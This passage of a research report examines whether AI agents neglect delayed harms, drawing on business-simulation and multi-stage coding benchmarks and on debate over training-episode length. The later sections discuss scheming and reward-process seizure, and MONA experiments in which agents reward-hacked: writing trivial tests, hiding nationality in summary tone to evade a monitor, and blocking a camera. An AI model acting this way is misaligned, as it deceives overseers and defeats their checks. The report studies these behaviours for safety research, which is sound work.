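A model's costs can also rise slowly while it appears to be doing well. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had five models manage 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 days. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a rule-based program. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month, including products that weren't selling. It bought 80 more units of one of them when the warehouse already held 2,158, which cost about 65 yuan a day to store.

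In 13 of the 15 language-model runs in AutoVend, assets grew more slowly late in the run than early on. One would expect this pattern from slowly accumulating mistakes, but the weather, holidays and stock levels had also changed, so the paper draws no conclusion about the cause.

*E-Commerce Bench* provides better evidence about learning than about slow harm. Eighteen models ran up to four online stores for a year, and GPT-5.6 Sol turned 100,000 yuan into an average of 1.43 million. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. Sixteen of the models showed no clear sign of negotiating lower prices as the year went on. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which comes from the team that built the benchmark, improved the most. Overpaying slightly on each purchase is a steady loss, but a buyer can start bargaining harder at any point.

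| Simulation | Length | What arrives late | Matched control for the delay | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMB Bench | 90 days | Smaller orders after short deliveries; cash shortages | Yes: the same business with customers who don't react | 3 of 16 models beat a fixed rule |
| STOCKTAKE | 26 weeks | Goods ordered weeks earlier; effects of hidden shocks | Partial: two reference programs face the same events | 2 of 4 models did worse than a rule that ignores warnings |
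| CEO-Bench | 500 days | Results of research, cancellations, reputation | No | All 16 models finished below a tuned program |
| MerchantBench | 365 days | Refunds, reviews, payments | No | The best set-up reached 27% of the human average |
| E-Commerce Bench | 365 days | Returns, payments, reputation | No | 16 of 18 models showed no clear progress in bargaining |
| AutoVend | 180 days | Deliveries, spoilage, storage costs | No | 4 of 5 models finished below a rule-based program |

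SMB Bench is the only one of these designs that can show a slow-acting failure fairly directly. The buyer's own decisions drive customers away. The normal quarter shows how the same model performs without that effect, and a replay can test whether a different decision would have helped. Its saved mornings could also provide the well-run checkpoints that the horizon residual requires.

STOCKTAKE has a good control for judging the quality of decisions, but its hidden problems don't come from the agent's own decisions, so it is better evidence about whether agents act on the problems they diagnose. The MerchantBench and AutoVend logs contain plausible examples of delayed losses, but neither benchmark has a control to measure what the mistakes cost. Replaying the Claude Opus 4.8 run with a full range of products would measure that. In CEO-Bench and E-Commerce Bench, a low final balance could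 come from slow harm or just as easily from poor prices in the first month.

None of the six can show that short training episodes caused the failures. Most of the models are commercial, and their developers don't publish how long the training episodes lasted or which consequences the rewards covered. Other explanations fit many of the results. A model may order too little because it gives more weight to visible waste than to lost sales it can't see. It may also lose track of its plans. SMB Bench's notebook rejects entries above a certain length, and in 15 of its 54 runs Gemini 4 Argon went at least 40 days without saving a note.

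The training study by Bansal and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it compared practice with no practice but didn't compare short practice with long. A direct test would be to train copies of one open model on quarters that stop after 7, 30 or 90 days, with the same total amount of experience. If short episodes cause the problem, the copy trained on 7-day quarters should do about as well as the others in normal quarters but clearly worse in quarters where customers react.

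## Software written in stages: damage that each stage's tests pass

Simulated customers lose patience only in the way their designers specify. In software tasks, designers don't need to write a rule for how early decisions affect later ones, because an agent that extends a program has to build on the code it already wrote.

Standard coding benchmarks don't measure this effect. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 problems from real open-source projects. As OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, the model receives the text of one issue and the code from before the fix. It changes the code without seeing the tests, and solves the problem if all the tests pass. The next problem starts from different code, written by people, so the model never has to build on its own change.

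Suppose the task is to make a program accept dates in a second format. One model adds a special case in each of the twelve places where the program reads a date. Another moves all the date handling into one function. Both versions pass the tests. Adding a third format later would take twelve edits in the first version and one in the second, but the benchmark doesn't include that change.

### Extending the same program

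SlopCodeBench, by Orlanski and colleagues, includes the later requests. Its 36 problems have a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent gets a new piece of the specification and its code from the previous checkpoint, but it doesn't see the earlier conversation or the tests. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal structure.

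None of the 15 models in the paper completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Those tests include the ones from earlier checkpoints, so a model that makes a mistake at the second checkpoint and never repairs it fails every later checkpoint too. Counting only each checkpoint's new tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%.

The researchers also measured the code itself. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function $f$ gets a mass,

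$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)},$$

where $SLOC$ is the number of lines of code and $CC$ is the cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the function (roughly one more than the number of decisions in it). Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

Over the eight checkpoints of a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines with a complexity of 13 to 240 lines with a complexity of 92, which raised its mass from about 80 to about 1,425. The model first used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options, but later replaced it with a hand-written loop that handles each of seven options twice, once for each way of typing it.

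Verbosity is the share of lines that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines in the program. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories at up to 30 points in their history. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in these repositories. Human code often got worse too, with erosion rising in 53% of the repositories with enough history and verbosity in 68%. Erosion in the agents' code grew five times as fast per step, but the steps are hard to compare. An agent's step adds a set of features to a small new program, while the step between two measured points in a repository's history could be almost any amount of work on a program of any age.

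The researchers tried one prompt that warned against specific bad habits, such as needless checks and oversized functions, and another that told the agent to plan first. These prompts lowered initial erosion by up to 62.3% and initial verbosity by up to 34.8%. The code then deteriorated about as fast as without them, although a modest slowdown would be hard to detect with so few runs. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average.

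### An early choice that becomes expensive

The code-search problem described near the beginning shows how the damage is supposed to happen. At the first two checkpoints, the program searches for exact text or for matches to regular expressions, which are patterns of characters, so it can treat every file as a string of characters, whatever the programming language.

At the third checkpoint, the program must search for patterns of code. In the pattern `f($X, $X)`, `$X` stands for any single piece of code, and both occurrences must match the same text. The pattern should match `f(g(1, 2), g(1, 2))`, but a character-by-character search can't easily identify which comma separates the two arguments of `f`. The program now needs a parser for each language to turn the text into a tree of nested parts. The fourth checkpoint adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages.

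An agent that handled everything in one loop now has to rebuild the loop or keep adding branches to it. By the fifth checkpoint, one solution had a 117-line function with a branch for every kind of rule.

In an earlier version of the study, all seven set-ups passed every test at the first two checkpoints, whether they had built an extensible structure or hard-coded the kinds of rule. At the third checkpoint, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 40 of 44 tests, while GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark each passed 23 and failed all six tests of core functions. By the fifth checkpoint, those two models' failures had grown from 21 each to 40 each.

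A test that stopped after two checkpoints would have rated all seven as equal. But these results don't prove that the early design caused the later failures. Matching code patterns is harder than matching text, and a model that plans for extensions may also be better at writing parsers. One could find out by giving GPT-5.2 Codex the code that Opus 4.6 had written by the second checkpoint, but SlopCodeBench has no such control. Overall, the share of checkpoints at which agents passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, but that may be because the later checkpoints were harder.

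### Whether eroded code fails more often

If erosion does harm, agents should do worse when they extend more eroded programs. Orlanski and colleagues checked this in an appendix. Erosion had practically no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and only a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.167). The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for cost. Changing the erosion measure's complexity threshold or the weight it gives to size didn't make it a useful predictor.

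The prompt comparison is closer to an experiment, because the prompts changed the code while the tasks stayed the same. With the warning against bad habits, GPT-5.4's average erosion fell from 0.51 to 0.28, but the share of checkpoints whose new tests it passed rose only from 23.5% to 25.5%. For GPT-5.5, that share fell from 28.1% to 24.0%. Orlanski's *GPT 5.4 Oddities* similarly reports that GPT-5.4 improved on its predecessors in every measure of code quality but failed more tests.

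Verbosity is also a doubtful sign of harm. In a post about the benchmark's first release, Orlanski and colleagues suggested that verbose code might be easier for a model to understand later. The widely used transformers library has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average of 0.44, because each model family in it has its own copy of similar code.

The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, but much of the increase may be the ordinary cost of working on a longer program. The data therefore give little support to the claim that ugly code causes real harm, at least for agents over three to eight checkpoints. They would not show harm that takes twenty checkpoints to appear or that affects only human programmers.

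### The same task on human code and on agent code

A better test keeps the later task the same and varies who wrote the code it builds on. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* by adding a step to ordinary benchmark problems. They deleted the bodies of the functions involved in each issue and had an agent rewrite them, keeping only versions that passed the existing tests and didn't already solve the issue. The agent then tried to solve the issue twice, once starting from its own code and once from the original human code.

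The study used four models and four benchmarks, which gives 16 comparisons. Agents solved fewer issues on agent code than on human code in 12 comparisons, more in three and the same number in one. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% to 32.0% of issues solved, on a benchmark with longer changes across several files. In 454 cases only one of the two attempts succeeded, and in 64% of those it was the attempt on human code.

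When the agent's rewrite had changed how the code checks its inputs or handles errors, the odds that the successful attempt was the one on human code were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, the human function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version carries on with an empty value. If no existing test covers that case, both versions pass, and the problem appears only when later code receives the empty value. The complexity and length of the rewritten functions did not predict which attempt would fail.

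That is closer to a slow-acting failure than a high erosion score is. Agents left 86% of these differences in place when they moved on to the second task. But a language model that reviewed the failures linked the difference to the failed test in only about a fifth of cases, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

The comparison may also favour human code for reasons unrelated to maintainability. People wrote the later tests with the human code in mind, so an agent's version could fail them by behaving differently but reasonably. The repositories are public, so the models may have seen the original code in training. Still, the result agrees with ChainSWE, in which agents fixed fewer bugs after inheriting their own earlier changes.

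*SWE-CI* (2026) follows codebases through longer series of changes and measures maintainability by whether later modifications work. The 20 models it tested had particular trouble with regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. A developer can catch many regressions immediately by rerunning the old tests, so finding them doesn't always require a long test.

### Code that maintainers would reject

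An experienced programmer may spot problems in code before anyone extends it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers didn't know which were which. They approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR adjusted the models' results for this strictness. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

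Some of the rejected changes broke other code or didn't properly fix the issue, but these are ordinary bugs that better tests could find. Others were verbose or ignored the project's standards, and only these might cause slow-acting harm. Reviewers who object to poor structure are predicting later trouble, and nobody extended the rejected code to check whether they were right. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after a review, as human contributors normally do.

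*Needle in the Repo* (2026) automates part of this judgment by combining hidden tests of behaviour with checks on the code's structure. Systems passed only 4.3% of the cases about controlling dependencies between parts of a program, and 15.2% of those about dividing responsibilities between parts. Structural checks can detect damage on the first day, but only the kinds that their designers expected.

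### Whether newer models can clean up

Shortcuts in a tangled program are no longer slow-acting failures if a model can easily rewrite the program whenever it needs to. SlopCodeBench lets agents restructure their code at every checkpoint, so newer models could already do this. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard lists their results, including results for the same models at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons.

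| Model and effort | Checkpoints whose new tests it passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 29.1% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 27.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
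| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

At the highest effort setting tested, GPT-6 Astra's code is about as verbose as the median human repository. Erosion has hardly improved since GPT-5.5. Higher effort produces cleaner code but costs about three to four times as much, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed slightly fewer checkpoints at higher effort. The figures are averages over all checkpoints, so they don't show whether the newer models' code deteriorates more slowly.

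Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* uses larger tasks in existing projects. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 57.9% of them by the basic standard but only 34.7% by a "tasteful" standard that also includes code quality.

The best evidence that repair takes little effort comes from a test in which the prompt explicitly requested it. Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) uses the code of Proof, a document editor whose live collaboration system kept crashing. The opening prompt called the code "vibecoded slop" and asked how to rebuild it from first principles. Claude Fable 5 scored 91 out of 100 for its rewrite, while two senior engineers scored 89 and 96. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5, largely because it left most of the old system in place.

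This is a large improvement, but it comes from one task and one run per model, and the models received different follow-up instructions. Every also doesn't report what the rewrites cost. The prompt gave the models the diagnosis, but an agent working alone would have to recognise that another patch was no longer enough. In Proof's case, the diagnosis came after repeated crashes had already cut users off from important work.

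## The case for and against training on longer episodes

If agents neglect late harm because their training episodes end too soon, the obvious remedy is to train them on longer ones. But longer episodes are expensive and may carry a safety risk of their own. Whether they are worth it depends largely on premise 3 of the argument, that nothing else makes agents cautious about late harm.

### What language models already know about late harm

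The main objection to premise 3, raised at the outset, is that a language model can learn about late harm from reading. OpenAI Five, by contrast, learned only from its own games. People rely on second-hand knowledge too. For example, most people who are careful with debt have never gone bankrupt.

Training on short episodes can still produce behaviour that works over longer periods. Farquhar and colleagues point out that training that looks only one step ahead can produce behaviour that is coherent over many steps, as when a model trained to predict the next token writes a coherent paragraph. Developers already count on something similar for safety. In Carlsmith's example, a user asks for help building a bomb. The training episode is one short conversation, but the developer wants the model to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. Instructions can also make a model more cautious,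 as the advice to cover every customer did in SMB Bench.

The objection holds only if a model acts on its knowledge when doing so has an immediate downside, and if this tendency persists through training that never rewards it.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tested a simple case of acting on a later reward by adapting the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or a larger reward for waiting. At each of 20 steps, a model either eats its marshmallow, which earns 1 point and ends the run, or waits. Waiting to the end earns 2 points, and the instructions explain the offer at the start. Eight models completed 84,540 runs under 64 combinations of conditions, which varied the role the model played, whether it saw other agents' choices and whether it had to question itself before answering.

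The models waited to the end in 82.4% of runs, averaged over the conditions. Two models made more than half of the early claims.

| Model | Early claims | Approximate share of its runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4,545 | 43% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 3,350 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,123 | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,363 | 13% |
| Devstral Small | 1,183 | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B | 934 | 9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 267 | 3% |
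| GPT-4o mini | 15 | 0.1% |

(The shares assume that every model had the same number of runs. The counts leave out 245 claims whose stated reasons fitted none of the study's categories.)

Much of the impatience came from the assigned roles. At any step, the odds of claiming the marshmallow early were 8.65 times as high for a model playing a child as for one playing an adult, and about four times as high for a model told it craved marshmallows as for one told nothing about its tastes. Without these roles, nearly every run lasted to the end. A model told to play a hungry child is arguably just following instructions when it takes the marshmallow.

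The results are hard to reconcile with heavy discounting. At γ = 0.95 per step, the later reward is worth only $2 \times 0.95^{20} \approx 0.72$ at the start, so an agent that maximised this return would claim immediately. Waiting gives a higher return only if γ is above about 0.966, and most of the models behaved as if it was.

Models that had to question themselves had 10% higher odds of claiming early, so more deliberation didn't make them more patient. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small also became more likely to claim again in the last six steps, when most of the wait was over. A ten-step version of the test would have missed this.

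The experiment provides little evidence about slow-acting losses because the choice is so stylised. The instructions state the later reward and when it will arrive, so the model doesn't have to discover that its own conduct has a delayed effect, and no effects build up from step to step. The marshmallow test is also famous enough that a model could recognise which answer people admire. The result counts against the claim that language models always take the earliest reward, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe success in the experiment as necessary but not sufficient for reliability in real work.

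The models in SMB Bench were much newer, and they often noticed a problem without acting on it. Shen and colleagues describe a small case of this, in which one of their web agents had to find a code repository created in 2022. The agent wrote that the repository it had found dated from 2021 and didn't meet the criteria, then submitted it anyway.

Training on short episodes would also probably make a cautious model less cautious. Suppose that protecting customers costs $10 a day and prevents a loss of $1,000 in the third week. In seven-day episodes, a careful attempt always finishes $70 behind an otherwise identical careless one, so training makes care less likely. In 30-day episodes, the careful attempt finishes $700 ahead. Short episodes therefore train against caution wherever it lowers earnings within the episode, even if the model was very cautious at the start. The model may still be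 able to explain why customers leave after it has learned not to spend money on keeping them.

How much caution a model loses this way depends on how often it faces such a choice in training and on whether the habit spreads to other tasks. The comparison of 7-, 30- and 90-day quarters proposed earlier could measure the loss if researchers also tested the model before training.

### Whether long episodes encourage long-term goals

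Penalizing agents for attending to what comes after the episode also helps safety, because the penalty falls on agents that pursue their own aims after it ends. Carlsmith discusses scheming, in which a model behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. Such a plan requires a "beyond-episode goal", meaning that the model cares about outcomes that come too late to affect its training.

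Carlsmith considers a model trained on episodes lasting a calendar month. Even if this model cared only about its reward within the episode, it would have a reason to support an attempt to seize control of the reward process if the attempt could increase its reward within the month. A model trained on five-minute episodes would have far less opportunity to gain reward this way.

Training on month-long episodes might also make a model more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the month. The model would have practised reasoning about distant consequences and would know more about them, so it would already have habits useful for pursuing a longer-term goal. This matters most if a model's goals are hard to separate from its habits and patterns of attention. If the model instead had a general planning ability that could serve any goal, the extra practice would make less difference.

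Carlsmith also has an intuition that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to go on to care about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. Carlsmith calls it "very hazy" and doesn't know how to justify it. One possible justification is that a short limit is simpler for a model to represent than a long one, but it isn't clear that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month".

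The main argument on the other side is that training never directly rewards a goal beyond the episode. Whether episodes are long or short, training penalises a model that gives up reward during an episode for something it wants afterwards. Developers can add to this pressure by offering the model, for example, fewer gold coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and training it not to accept. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. Once it understands this, a model that wants coins in the long run might refuse the offer to avoid having its goal changed.

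Short episodes don't guarantee short-term goals. A model given five minutes for a maths problem may still have the goal that somebody solves it later, because goals have no time limit by default. Carlsmith nonetheless concludes that longer episodes raise the probability of a beyond-episode goal "at least somewhat".

That is a modest conclusion from a conceptual argument, and Carlsmith's analysis includes no experiment comparing models trained on episodes of different lengths. Part of the argument is also weaker for simulated businesses, where a 90-day quarter may take only hours to run, leaving the model little time to influence the real world before its reward arrives. The model would still get months' worth of practice in planning ahead, so the concern about habits remains.

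### MONA: one step at a time, with farsighted approval

MONA, which trains with γ = 0, is meant to give agents foresight without long-horizon training. It is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in an unwanted way by taking at least two steps, each of them necessary.

The agent takes an action, and the environment returns the immediate reward, $r^I$. An overseer then estimates how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task, without seeing what it actually led to. This estimate is the approval, $r^A$. Training adjusts the policy to choose

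$$a_i = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \,\right],$$

where $s_i$ is the current state. Ordinary training would also add the rewards from all later steps. The approval can come from a formula, human ratings or another model. It can also take a long time to produce, because the overseer can work on recorded actions.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. One was the programming task mentioned earlier, in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the agent answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Both agents received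 the same scores, but the program's score also counted as credit for the tests only in ordinary training.

In the second environment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

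The ordinary agent scored higher than that by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed near 0.4.

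The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can collect the reward twice. With perfect approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time never learned this trick, and agents with longer horizons learned it more often. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well.

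The experiment shows a drawback of a longer horizon, although a blocked camera isn't a slow-acting loss. The longer horizon lets the agent learn from later consequences, but it also lets the agent learn to exploit mistakes in how the later reward is calculated.

The problem returns when approval is based on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the result served as the approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues object to simulated hindsight, the method used in *RLHS*, though they accept that it may help with flattery in a single answer. A simulated outcome can reveal a slow-acting loss that the overseer didn't foresee, but it also gives the agent a way to exploit the simulation's flaws.

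### The limits of the overseer's foresight

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the later return under an optimal policy, a perfectly trained MONA agent is optimal too. If the approval reflects how well an imperfect expert would do from the next state, the agent does at least as well as that expert. They give "Move 37" as an example of a good strategy that MONA would probably miss. The Go program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol, and top players at first took it for a blunder.

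Slow-acting harms are particularly hard to handle with approval because the overseer judges one step at a time. Suppose an agent runs a wholesaler and sometimes delivers less than a customer ordered. The overseer would have to penalize each short delivery for its share in the customer's eventual departure. That is fairly easy if every short delivery reduces later orders a little. It is much harder if the customer leaves after the sixth one, because the right penalty for the third depends on what the agent does next.

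MONA doesn't remove every incentive to deceive, because the agent can still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. It also doesn't fully answer Carlsmith, who argues that rewarding short behaviour for its predicted long-term results also encourages a model to pursue long-term goals, so the risk of scheming remains. For example, an evaluator might be able to tell that a plan will make a company successful in three years but not whether it will also do harm elsewhere, which would make it hard to know which long-term goal the training had encouraged. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA only removes an incentive and can't guarantee good behaviour. They advise against using it on current systems, where they think better monitoring should come first.

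Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with an imperfect overseer. Heath first confirmed from the original team's released data that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and the MONA agent in none. This checked the published figures but did not independently repeat the training. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained to predict intended behaviour and cheating from recorded actions. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

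That run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original runs lasted about a million. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Most configurations were also run only once. So it is still unclear whether more training would make learned approval useful or bring back the cheating.

### What each remedy would catch

For a known danger, developers can also skip both kinds of training and instead write a rule or have something outside the agent check its work. The three approaches catch different losses.

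| Remedy | What it can catch | What it misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer episodes | Losses that arrive before the new end and lower the reward, including ones nobody foresaw | Later or unmeasured losses; strategies that no training opponent uses | Time, noisier learning, possibly longer-term goals |
| Short episodes with farsighted approval | Losses at any distance that the overseer can predict | Losses the overseer doesn't understand | Expert judgment at every step; good strategies the overseer can't follow |
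| Fixed rules and outside checks | Known harms, and gradual changes in a measure that somebody watches | New kinds of harm; damage that doesn't affect the measure | False alarms, lost flexibility, upkeep |

Of these options, only longer episodes can teach an agent about a delayed effect its designers don't know about. But the agent has to experience the real effect, which takes time. In the machine example, an agent needed about 32 episodes to learn that consistently failing to oil the machine was costly. If each episode were a real business quarter, those episodes would take one business eight years. Carlsmith likewise argues that there isn't enough time to train on year-long attempts to raise a company's profits. A simulator removes the wait, but then the agent can learn only the delayed effects that the designers built in.

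Training on longer episodes is more attractive in a simulator. OpenAI Five won more games with a longer discount horizon, and the web agents did best when their step limit rose gradually. Episodes of 90 days would be reasonable for a simulated wholesaler whose customers react, but they would do little for a coding agent that submits its work after an hour.

Farsighted approval suits that case better, because an experienced programmer can object to date handling scattered across twelve places before anybody asks for a third format. However, approval trains the agent on the reviewer's predictions, and a reviewer who dislikes harmless untidiness will train the agent to spend effort removing it. SlopCodeBench found only a weak link between eroded code and later test failures, so reviewers may make this mistake in practice.

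When the harm is familiar, writing a rule takes less effort than training on longer episodes. A rule can require a buyer to keep a minimum level of stock, or a coding agent to run all the old tests before it submits. Farquhar and colleagues note that a "safe envelope" of permitted actions works for tasks like managing a data centre's workloads, where designers know which actions are risky. In most real settings, there are too many ways to reach the same result for rules to cover them all. For example, the trained buyer in SMB Bench could have obeyed a rule against short deliveries by making the emergency purchases that drained its cash.

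Outside checks can measure the total instead of the individual steps. The shop from the beginning of this report loses 0.1% of its trade a day. If its daily takings vary independently with a standard deviation of 5%, a comparison of weeks 9 to 12 with weeks 1 to 4 would show a drop of about 5.4%, four times the standard error of 1.3%. The owner would almost certainly notice the loss when it reached 8%, instead of at the end of the year, when it would be 31%. This check requires no training, but somebody has to choose the right measure, and the loss has to be reversible at 8%.

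Checks can also look for decisions that would spoil later work without anyone noticing. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a monitor that links an agent's decisions to evidence in its records, and reports five research tasks in which the monitor intervened. In one, a fallback procedure had changed how the experiment set its random numbers, and the monitor told the user and restored the original method. In another, an apparent improvement came from new training examples, which the monitor traced to the data reserved for validation. Errors like these could have distorted every later experiment that built on the results. The five cases show that such a monitor can work, but they don't measure how often it misses errors.

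Reviewing everything isn't a realistic alternative. Chen and colleagues, in *The Horizon Gap*, observe that approval of every action before it takes effect is incompatible with agents that run unattended for a long time. Developers also have to be careful about using a monitor's verdicts as a training reward. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is the kind the monitor can't detect. (Their loan experiment is only partial evidence for this. The agent hid nationality in its tone even when the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality openly.)

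All three remedies are less effective against an opponent, who can search for whatever they leave out. KataGo's developers added positions from the ring attack to its training, and researchers then found the "gift" attack. An overseer who knew about the ring attack could have approved the move that defended against it without recognising the danger of the gift attack.

Developers can also combine real consequences with approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that counts the actual rewards over a limited number of further steps, $M$, and then adds the overseer's judgment:

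$$\sum_{j=i}^{i+M} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I_j \;+\; r^A_{i+M+1}.$$

For the wholesaler, this could mean a month of real profits followed by an expert's assessment of the stock, the contracts and the customers' patience. The agent would learn from any loss that appeared within the month, foreseen or not, and the assessment would cover losses that might come later.

Choosing $M$ is difficult because the safe length depends on how many steps the cheat takes, which developers of a real system wouldn't know in advance. In a harder version of Camera Dropbox, where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, it could have a longer horizon without learning to cheat. Developers would have to keep $M$ low to prevent cheating, and it may then be too short to include the third week, when the customers start to leave.
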